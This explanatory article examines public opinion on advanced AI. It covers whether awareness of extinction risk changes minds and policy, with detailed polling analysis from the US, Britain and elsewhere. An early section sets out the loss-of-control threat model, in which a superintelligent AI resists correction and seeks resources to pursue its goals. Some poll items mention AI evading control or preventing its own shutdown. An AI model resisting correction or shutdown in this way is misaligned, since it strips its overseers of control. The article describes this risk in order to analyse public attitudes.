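# Public opinion on advanced AI, and whether awareness of its risks changes minds and policy

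## What is the awareness argument?

Public opinion on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people outside the field know, believe and want done about AI systems that may come to outperform them at most kinds of mental work. The firms that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are openly trying to build such systems. The heads of all three have also signed a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. The awareness argument, which some campaigners draw from this situation, is that most voters and politicians would oppose the attempt if someone explained the danger to them, and that hardly anyone has so far. To explain why the companies' own staff know the warnings well but keep working, supporters of the argument often add that people who doubt the danger are the ones who take such jobs and stay in them.

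### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at almost all mental tasks. Campaigners sometimes use a stricter definition. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for an international ban on superintelligence, defines it in *The Direct Institutional Plan* as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

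The worry begins with how companies make these systems. Engineers set up a large network of numerical connections and have computers adjust it repeatedly until the outputs score well, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can simply read the resulting system's aims from the numbers, and good scores in training do not guarantee good behaviour in situations that training never covered. Researchers call the job of making AI reliably do what its makers intend "alignment". When alignment fails in a weak system, people can usually notice and correct it. A system far more capable than its makers might resist correction, because continuing to run and controlling more resources would help it reach almost any goal.

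Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He added that most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, make a stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

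The best-known warning is a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. Professors at Chinese universities had signed too, but no leaders from Meta had, according to the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories on the first day.

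The organisers of the CAIS statement on AI wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show everyone how many experts shared it. To that end, they left out any probability, date or policy, so a person can sign it while favouring a ban, a larger safety budget, or a plan to build advanced AI first and more carefully. Members of the public can agree with it just as easily. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about the statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, as the group notes in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

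### Is persuasion the easy part?

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI scientists about the future of their field, made an early version of the awareness argument in December 2022. Colleagues often told her that the case for danger was too sophisticated for the public. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she replied that she had never had trouble discussing it with strangers, including taxi drivers. She guessed that the sceptics who can't be persuaded are mostly in intellectual circles close to the field, and thought that most people had never heard the arguments. She also noticed that many people might need no convincing that there is a problem, yet did not seem to consider it the most pressing one, which fits poorly with the idea that ignorance is the obstacle.

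Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's lobbying campaign, turns this idea into a four-step process in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Campaigners first get people's attention, which ControlAI does with advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians. They then give people information, in writing or in a face-to-face briefing. The third step is persuasion, by which Alfour means getting people to care, and the fourth is action. He thinks most AI policy organisations act as though persuasion were the bottleneck, worrying about respectability and choosing tamer topics. In his experience, persuasion is "literally the easiest step", because people already care about staying alive. His evidence is mostly ControlAI's own record with British lawmakers, 112 of whom had backed its campaign when he wrote.

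Alfour names action as a bottleneck in this pipeline, alongside attention and information, so he does not hold that telling people is enough. He also uses "persuasion" narrowly. One commenter objected that the word normally means convincing somebody that a claim is true, which is often a further step after informing them. If listeners must already believe that superintelligence could kill everyone before Alfour's persuasion step begins, then the hard part may be convincing them of that, which he counts as information.

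ControlAI published a longer statement of the case in spring 2026. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour blame the public's ignorance on experts who discuss their worries freely at parties but stay quiet in public. They report that one honest conversation is often enough to persuade someone. They also attach two conditions that the slogan version leaves out. Awareness has to spread through the whole of society, because governments ignore demands from one small faction, and it has to concern extinction specifically, because people who merely dislike AI will settle for half-measures.

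Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an expert who sounds ashamed of worrying about AI teaches the audience to dismiss the worry. He recalls a dinner at which the boldest thing the other guests would tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that it might start within three years. Soares also reports that of roughly seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky asked to endorse their book, five gave strong praise and one gave qualified praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public.

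Soares admits that his other example can support either side. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that, roughly, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend of Soares who helped to draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argued that politicians saw it as ordinary meddling with a young industry, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. A commenter replied that a stronger bill would have given opponents more to attack, and that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Anecdotes cannot separate these explanations, because warnings became blunter over the same years that AI became more capable.

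Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, agrees that awareness is low but disagrees about how much it achieves. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he sorts policymakers into four levels. At Level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1 they are convinced of it themselves, at Level 2 they push for safety, and at Level 3 they push even when it hurts their own interests or leaves them isolated. By his count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and about three had reached Level 3. He expects almost nothing from one meeting with a busy official. For comparison, he cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. In his view, people come round after hearing the same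 thing repeatedly from independent sources. People who want much the same outcome therefore disagree about whether one good briefing is enough.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the awareness argument runs as follows.

1. Most voters and politicians have not heard the case against building superintelligence. A survey can test this by asking people why anyone fears advanced AI before the questionnaire supplies a reason. The premise fails if most of them can already give the reasons and remain unmoved. Segerie reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball sees something like this in global policy circles, where officials have heard talk of human-level AI and treat it as an American construct.

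2. When people hear the case, most of them accept it. The best evidence would be an experiment that shows the argument to a random half of the participants, shows the other half something unrelated, and questions everyone again weeks later. It should also let some participants hear the replies, since in politics opponents answer back. Campaigners' meetings are weaker evidence, because the politicians who accept an invitation may be the ones already inclined to listen. If belief hardly moves, or fades within a month, the premise is in trouble. It is also in trouble, less obviously, if most people were worried before anyone told them anything.

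3. People who accept the case go on to support a halt or strict rules. Here the test is whether support for a policy rises along with belief, and whether it survives a mention of the costs. J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, when an interviewer asked whether the government could pause. Vance did not know, Soares recounts, because China might not pause too. An even harsher example appears in the comments under *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the forum version of ControlAI's plan: Elon Musk heard that AI was dangerous and helped to found OpenAI. ControlAI's side answered that entrepreneurs start companies whatever they hear, whereas governments spread decisions over many people, which favours caution.

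4. Public support changes policy. Historical cases in which opinion moved first and law followed would count in favour, provided that nothing else, such as a disaster, explains both. Large and lasting majorities without a law count against. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even at the price of slower progress, during a period when federal policy was removing barriers for the industry.

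5. AI company staff who reject the case do so because of who joins and who stays. To check this, a researcher would compare new recruits with equally qualified people who turned the job down, and would track whether views change after hiring. If staff turn out to be as worried as outside experts, there is little disagreement to explain. Miotti and colleagues themselves say that many researchers at AI companies are worried about extinction.

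AI researchers have heard the case for danger more often than most people, so those who reject it look like evidence that hearing it is not enough. The claim about staff is meant to answer this objection by pointing to a selection effect, meaning a difference that comes from who enters a group and who leaves it. That would explain the researchers' doubts without weakening the case for danger, but it would not explain why the company heads who signed the 2023 statement kept building, since they had heard the warning and publicly endorsed it.

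Even if all five premises hold, the danger might not be real. People can grasp the short version of the case, that building something much smarter than ourselves is reckless, in half an hour. Many of the replies are technical and take longer to understand, so someone who has heard only one side has not tested the case much. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a long review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) treats the book's central questions as open. Polling people who have just heard the argument will not settle those questions, and public indifference would not show that superintelligence is safe.

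### What one voter might think

Surveys and campaigners often combine five things, though a person can have some of them without the others. Carol, an invented voter, drives a school bus in Ohio. She heard a long radio interview about superintelligence and can repeat the main reasons for fearing it, so she has awareness, which doesn't require agreeing with those reasons. She also has belief, because she thinks the fear is probably right. When a pollster asks whether the government should forbid superintelligence until scientists can show it is safe, she says yes, which the pollster records as support for a policy.

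The pollster then asks what the country's most important problem is. Carol says the cost of groceries, then her mother's care, and doesn't think of AI. The issue has low salience for her, meaning that she ranks it well below others. In November she votes for a candidate who opposes all AI regulation, because she likes his position on hospitals. She has never written to anyone about AI or taken any other action on it. A campaigner who counts beliefs will call Carol a success, even though her congressman can safely ignore her views on AI.

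People who agree with a campaign do not necessarily act on it either. When Miotti and colleagues email their mailing list of 180,000 people to ask them to contact a lawmaker, about 2% do so.

Carol's brother has never heard of extinction risk, but he would ban advanced AI immediately because a data centre is going up behind his house and he expects his electricity bill to rise. He may well vote on the issue. One commenter on Segerie's essay thinks anger like his is close to the best campaigners could hope for, since a capable politician can turn it into rules for AI companies. Miotti and colleagues would not count him as a gain, because they expect voters like him to produce weak, unfocused laws that would still let companies build superintelligence.

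## How many people think advanced AI is dangerous?

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In total, 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). The poll followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

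Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The awareness argument is about AI that escapes human control, and only a third of Americans put something like that first. But the question doesn't show how many people fear both. In a CBS News poll the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Someone who expects a terrorist to design a plague with AI would also pick "humans" in the Quinnipiac poll, and could be just as worried about extinction.

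Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity's survival. That is true in a weak sense, since "could potentially" is a double hedge. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could honestly say they are somewhat concerned, because everyone's life is at stake. The figure therefore fairly represents how many people don't dismiss the danger, but many of them may not expect it to happen.

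### Concern, risk and likelihood

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Asked whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is the sum of these three groups. "Fear" is a strong word for the 26% who chose "moderate", but even without them, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty.

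In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, and 26% thought such statements were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps many people distrust these executives in general but believe them when they speak against their own interest.

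The percentages are lower when polls ask how likely the danger is. The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Early in 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that one would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's much higher figure came after the September warnings, from a question that named AI and said "could potentially threaten" where YouGov had "will cause". These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap reflects a change in opinion.

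Adding a condition to a survey question can raise the share of people who say advanced AI is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans rate significant harm to humanity from advanced AI as very likely if companies build it "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards can agree with that. So can someone who is thinking of job losses, since significant harm can be far less severe than extinction.

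In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. So a large group thinks the danger is remote, while another large group gives odds that would be terrifying if they took them literally. Probably few of them do, since people rarely put numbers on events like this, and 15% may mean little more than "it could happen".

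Surveys about AI in general don't directly measure fear of superintelligence, although campaigners sometimes cite them as evidence of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 American adults, interviewed between 16 June and 19 July. Over the next ten years, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States, 18% expected a positive one, and 35% expected equally good and bad effects. The center also asked about thirteen areas of life, some of them in an earlier round in the spring. People were most pessimistic about privacy (69% negative), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%), and most hopeful about medical research, where 57% expected good results. The thirteen areas did not include human survival, so a respondent could be pessimistic about all of them without having thought about extinction.

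In a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6% put AI's risk to society at one of the top two points on a five-point scale (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). But the researchers had first described AI to everyone with examples such as self-driving cars and photo applications that recognise faces. When asked about generative AI, which writes text and makes images, 41.5% agreed that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and about a third disagreed. People who agree with that statement have little reason to fear an AI that acts against its makers, whatever else they dislike about the technology.

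### Prompted and unprompted answers

All these pollsters brought up the danger themselves. Researchers need an open question to find out who thinks of it unprompted, and the best example is now dated. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, surveyed 1,452 British adults for Rethink Priorities between 31 July and 2 August 2024. They asked people to write in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the categories by hand. After weighting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI or robots, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

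Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, using the same kind of question, found about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. All of these results predate the warnings of 2026, and the share may well be higher now.

When YouGov offered Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI, roughly double the share who named it in the open question. Elsey and Moss noticed that the increase is more striking than it looks, because nearly everyone filled all three blanks in the open question, whereas people who had the list seem to have ticked about two items on average. Every cause should therefore have scored lower on the list, as climate change did (38% against 58%), but AI scored higher.

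Elsey and Moss offer two guesses about why. Perhaps the idea doesn't occur to people, but they find it plausible once they see it in print. Or perhaps it does occur to them, but they worry about looking silly until they see from the list that it is an acceptable answer. The difference matters to campaigners. If the idea hasn't occurred to people, they need information, as the awareness argument holds. If they are censoring themselves, they need to hear others say it aloud. Soares's complaint about experts who sound ashamed of their worry fits the second guess better, but the survey can't show which is right.

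A list question in the United States gave nearly the same result as the British one. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens chose up to three likely causes of extinction on 14–16 August 2025. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Robots or AI got 16%, one point more than volcanoes and tsunamis. This is a stricter test than a question about concern, because people have only three choices and must pick AI over an older, familiar threat, so someone who is very worried about AI can still leave it out.

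At the bottom of that list, 3% of respondents chose a zombie apocalypse, as did 6% of adults under 30. Presumably most of them were joking or clicking at random, so some of the 16% who chose AI were probably doing the same.

Whether a survey offers a list of answers or blank spaces to fill in, it doesn't show whether people know the reasons for the fear. A respondent who writes "robots" may have followed the debate over alignment or may have seen *The Terminator*. In Annenberg's summer survey, 43% of Americans had heard, read or seen a lot or a great deal about AI and only 5% nothing at all, but that covers AI in general, including homework cheating and share prices. There is therefore only indirect support for the first premise of the awareness argument, that most people have not heard the case. In 2024 the danger was not on the minds of most Britons. By 2026 most Americans took it seriously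 when asked, but they may not have heard the argument for it.

### Why a serious risk can stay out of mind

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. Most of the 6% who prioritised AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

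This is strange, because nobody told by a doctor that they would probably die would rank the illness below petrol prices. One explanation is that many of the 27% don't believe their answer in the way they would believe a diagnosis. The idea sounds plausible when a pollster raises it, so they sincerely answer "likely", but they have not drawn any conclusions from it and may not think of it again for months.

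Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs put more weight on experience, arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI.

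Other surveys suggest that people see AI as more dangerous to society than to themselves. In Wisconsin's data, 48.6% saw high risk for society, but only 24.1% did when asked about "you personally". *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found the same pattern among 403 Americans in October 2025. In that survey, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Individually, 43% of respondents were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. This pattern makes sense for deepfakes or job losses, which may hit other people, but not for extinction, which would kill the respondent too. People who worry about AI for society but not for themselves probably have something other than extinction in mind.

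Travis M. also had people rate sixteen worries about AI, presented in random order. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, with jobs fourth. Superintelligence ranked lower, though its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned". The lower-ranked worries were rated too similarly for a sample of 403 to order them reliably. People who accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone would rate it as their top worry, and the participants clearly did not.

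In his study, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned than people who said they knew little. This counts against the idea that learning about the technology automatically makes people worry. It doesn't refute the more specific awareness argument, because people are poor judges of their own knowledge and can know about AI without having heard the case against superintelligence.

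### Party, age, sex and income

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans on most measures, though how much more depends heavily on the question.

| What people said | Left | Right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a high risk for society (October 2025) | Democrats 49% | Republicans 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| More concerned than excited about AI (June 2026) | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | Pew, in Roser |
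| AI will have a negative effect on the US (June–July 2026) | Democrats 41% | Republicans 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (September 2026) | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | Politico, in The Express Tribune |
| AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction, chosen from a list (August 2025) | Democrats 12% | Republicans 18% | YouGov |

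The party difference is reversed in the last line, probably because respondents could pick only three items from a list. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI. Elsey and Moss suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to name AI and were less likely to name climate change.

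Two YouGov polls from September 2026 show wider gaps. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned that AI could end humanity, whereas the two groups were level in 2023. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious". The parties seem to differ more over how grave the danger is than over whether it exists. In Politico's figures, six in ten Trump voters see at least a moderate risk to humanity, although the president himself dismisses it.

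Age matters about as much as party, and young Americans are at least as worried as older ones. In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority Pew Research Center (2026) had found in that group. In Annenberg's survey, 47% of respondents under 30 were negative about AI's effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In Wisconsin's data, the share who see a high risk for society falls steadily with age, from 57% of people aged 18 to 25 to 44% of those over 65. Young adults were also about twice as likely as the oldest group to pick AI from YouGov's list of extinction causes (21% against 11%), although that result should be treated with caution because the list also included zombies.

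Young people use AI a good deal, so lack of familiarity doesn't explain this. Across all ages, though, Annenberg found that 29% of heavy AI users were negative about its effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Using a chatbot may make people less worried, or people who dislike AI may avoid it, and we can't tell which from this kind of survey.

Women are somewhat more worried about AI in general. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men saw a high risk for society. They differed little on extinction, with 17% of women and 16% of men picking AI from YouGov's list. Income seems to make little difference. The richest of YouGov's three income groups chose AI slightly more often than the poorest (21% against 15%), but it included only 242 people, too few for a six-point gap to be strong evidence of a difference. In the Wisconsin survey,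 the results for all three education levels were within about a point of each other.

Travis M. put a dozen traits, including politics, income, religion and education, into one statistical model. Together they explained 8% of the variation in how worried people were about AI, so knowing all of these traits would help only a little in predicting how worried a person is.

### Britain, Australia and Asia

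Britons feel much as Americans do. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over on 16–22 April. It found that 41% agreed they were afraid of AI, 24% thought it was positive for humanity, and almost half would rather avoid technologies based on it. Young people are wary in Britain too. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI*, used a June survey of 2,055 adults and found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, use AI more regularly than older adults but also think it has more risks than benefits.

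In Australia, 64% of people say that the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the benefits and 34% say the reverse, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that only 25% of Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, based on a text-message survey of 3,543 adults in October 2025. That is well below Quinnipiac's 73%, probably because the question set a deadline and was asked a year earlier, rather than because Australians are more sceptical.

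Ipsos asked 23,000 adults in 30 countries the same questions about AI. Booth (2025), in *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds*, reports that people in Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada were more nervous about AI than people in the largest EU economies. Nervousness appeared to be linked to low trust in the government's ability to regulate AI. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys by the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic than Americans and Britons. YouGov found that 55% of Indians and 48% of Indonesians said they were likely to engage with AI-generated influencers on social media, compared with 11% in Britain, Denmark and the United States.

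Some of that optimism may come from who answers the surveys. Pew's study of 25 countries found that the young, the educated and frequent internet users were generally more enthusiastic about AI, according to IT-Online's summary. Online panels reach these people most easily, so in a country where many people are rarely online, a panel leaves out much of the less enthusiastic public and overstates optimism. Comparing education groups across countries also requires care. Pew Research Center (2025) counts people who finished upper secondary school as having more education in middle-income countries and less education in rich ones, because schooling differs so much between them.

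Online panels can mislead within one country as well. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, and some members click through carelessly for the reward. Roser excludes such polls and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question on a panel it had recruited at random and got 3%. Pollsters can instead choose whom to invite. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) explains that the British firm only admits people who live at addresses drawn from the Royal Mail's master list. This costs more but keeps volunteers out.

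Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers and Annenberg recruits its panel at random, so their totals are the most reliable in this section. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and weights the results to resemble the population, which corrects for age or past vote but not for careless answers. Its 16% for AI as a cause of extinction could easily be off by a few points, and differences of that size between countries or age groups mean little. The gap between 55% and 11% on AI influencers is probably too big to be explained by recruitment, but it reflects interest in virtual celebrities, and people who enjoy those may still think that superintelligence might kill everyone.

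## What do people want governments to do about it?

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), 64% of American adults said AI was moving too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But people who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want a law, let alone a ban. In polls about what should happen next, support for holding back the most advanced AI ranges from about a fifth of respondents to about four-fifths, and both extremes come from the same survey.

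The AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that polls voters to inform policymakers, ran that survey and published the wording and results in *AI Toplines* (2026). The Future of Life Institute has asked similar questions twice and reported the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and *AI Principles* (2026). The table lists these surveys alongside polls from organisations that don't campaign on AI. All of the samples are American.

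| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Options offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until there is proof that it is safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025 | Same | Support or oppose an immediate pause until there is proof of safety | 64% support |
| Future of Life Institute | Feb 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Agree or disagree with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
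| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Same | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Same | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
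| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Same | Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | Adults | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 23% another option or no answer |
| CBS News | Sept 2026 | Americans | Pace of development | Americans want to slow it, not stop it |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slow |

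### A majority for a ban and a majority against it

Three of the AI Policy Institute's questions are forced choices, which make people pick between stated options instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. Their results look contradictory. Voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to the same ban by 66% to 21%. The guardrails option would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks, including AI that helps people make bioweapons or that evades human control.

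Nobody has to be confused for this to happen. Suppose that 100 voters rank the three policies like this:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Guardrails | Ban | No regulation |
| 21 | Ban | Guardrails | No regulation |
| 9 | Guardrails | No regulation | Ban |
| 8 | No regulation | Guardrails | Ban |
| 7 | Guardrails | Can't choose between the other two | |
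| 13 | Can't choose between any of them | | |

Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for regulated development can each truthfully claim a majority of these 100 voters, depending on which two options a pollster offers. If the choice is between a ban and no regulation, 63 choose the ban (42 + 21) and 17 choose no regulation (9 + 8). If it is between a ban and guardrails, only the 21 who like the ban best choose it, and 66 choose guardrails (42 + 9 + 8 + 7). If it is between guardrails and no regulation, 79 choose guardrails and 8 choose no regulation, which is one point away from the real figure.

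These rankings are invented, and others would fit the results about as well. But anyone whose first choice is the ban should pick it over guardrails, so it was the first choice of at most about 21% of real voters. At least two-thirds of the 63% who supported the ban would therefore have preferred something else.

The 82% who say companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it are harder to classify. Since 66% of voters prefer guardrails to the ban, at least 48% must hold both views. The views are consistent because the statement doesn't mention a law, and the ban in the forced choice would outlaw any system more powerful than today's, even a slightly better chatbot. Someone who wants to forbid superintelligence but allow smaller improvements would agree with the statement and then choose guardrails. None of the polls in the table asked people to choose between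 guardrails and a ban on superintelligence alone, which is the comparison that a group like ControlAI most needs.

Voters were firmer in opposing new data centres. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the same survey, found that 57% would keep new data centres out of their community if the alternative were data centres with no AI rules, and 38% would if the alternative came with guardrails. Offering guardrails therefore cut support for this ban by a third, compared with two-thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. This may be because some voters worry about higher electricity bills, which safety rules for AI models wouldn't prevent.

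### Until when, and instead of what?

Much of the support for a halt is conditional on safety. In the autumn 2025 survey, 64% of respondents would hold back superhuman AI, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would wait for proof that it is safe (Future of Life Institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). An even larger share of the support was conditional for "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across many tasks. For that, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is safe.

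People who accept a conditional halt may expect very different delays. Someone who expects the safety tests to take six months can agree to it, and so can someone who thinks safety will never be proven. Their answers don't show how long they would accept a halt or whom they would trust to end it.

Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose stopping, most likely because they could choose to slow down instead, as 47% did. The Future of Life Institute had people rate an immediate pause separately from other approaches, so they could support it without giving up an option they preferred. All else equal, stopping should have been more popular in Quinnipiac's poll, because its condition was that a system's safety be evaluated, which takes less than proving the system safe, as the Institute's condition required.

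A middle option also attracts people who haven't thought much about the question, since it sounds reasonable and commits them to little. Some of Quinnipiac's 47% may have no considered preference for slowing down. The phrase "slow down" could mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a limit on computing power.

Offering "not sure" as an answer seems to have less effect on how many people say AI is advancing too fast. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, almost nobody was unsure, and more people answered "about right" or "too slow", but not "too fast". The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who say AI is advancing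 too fast are sure of that view.

Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, also inflates support for a halt. The Future of Life Institute asked about several approaches to AI development in turn, and the three most popular were heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. A drug company must run years of trials before selling a drug, while a software company can usually release a program without approval, so it is odd for the same people to want both for AI. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

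More than 80% of voters agreed with each of the AI Policy Institute's three statements about control, probably partly because people tend to agree with statements they are shown. Questions that ask people to choose between two opposing statements are less prone to this bias, because someone inclined to agree can agree with either one.

Unfamiliar words, by contrast, lower support. In the Future of Life Institute's February survey, 24% were unsure about prohibiting superintelligence, but only 13–14% were unsure whether people should be able to override AI systems or shut them down. The prohibition question did not define superintelligence, but it also proposed something more drastic than an off switch, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the unfamiliar word.

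In its autumn survey, the institute first told respondents that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The 64% figure therefore comes from people who had just read a short briefing, and the wider public might answer differently.

Of respondents who scored high on a test of what current AI systems can do, 72% wanted superhuman AI held back or never built, compared with 49% of low scorers. This gap may not show that knowing more about AI in general leads people to support a halt, because the test included questions about AI's ability to deceive people and to prevent its own shutdown. A high score therefore partly reflects having heard alarming news. People who called themselves advanced or expert users and people who work in technology were more relaxed about current development.

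### Do the sponsors get the answers they want?

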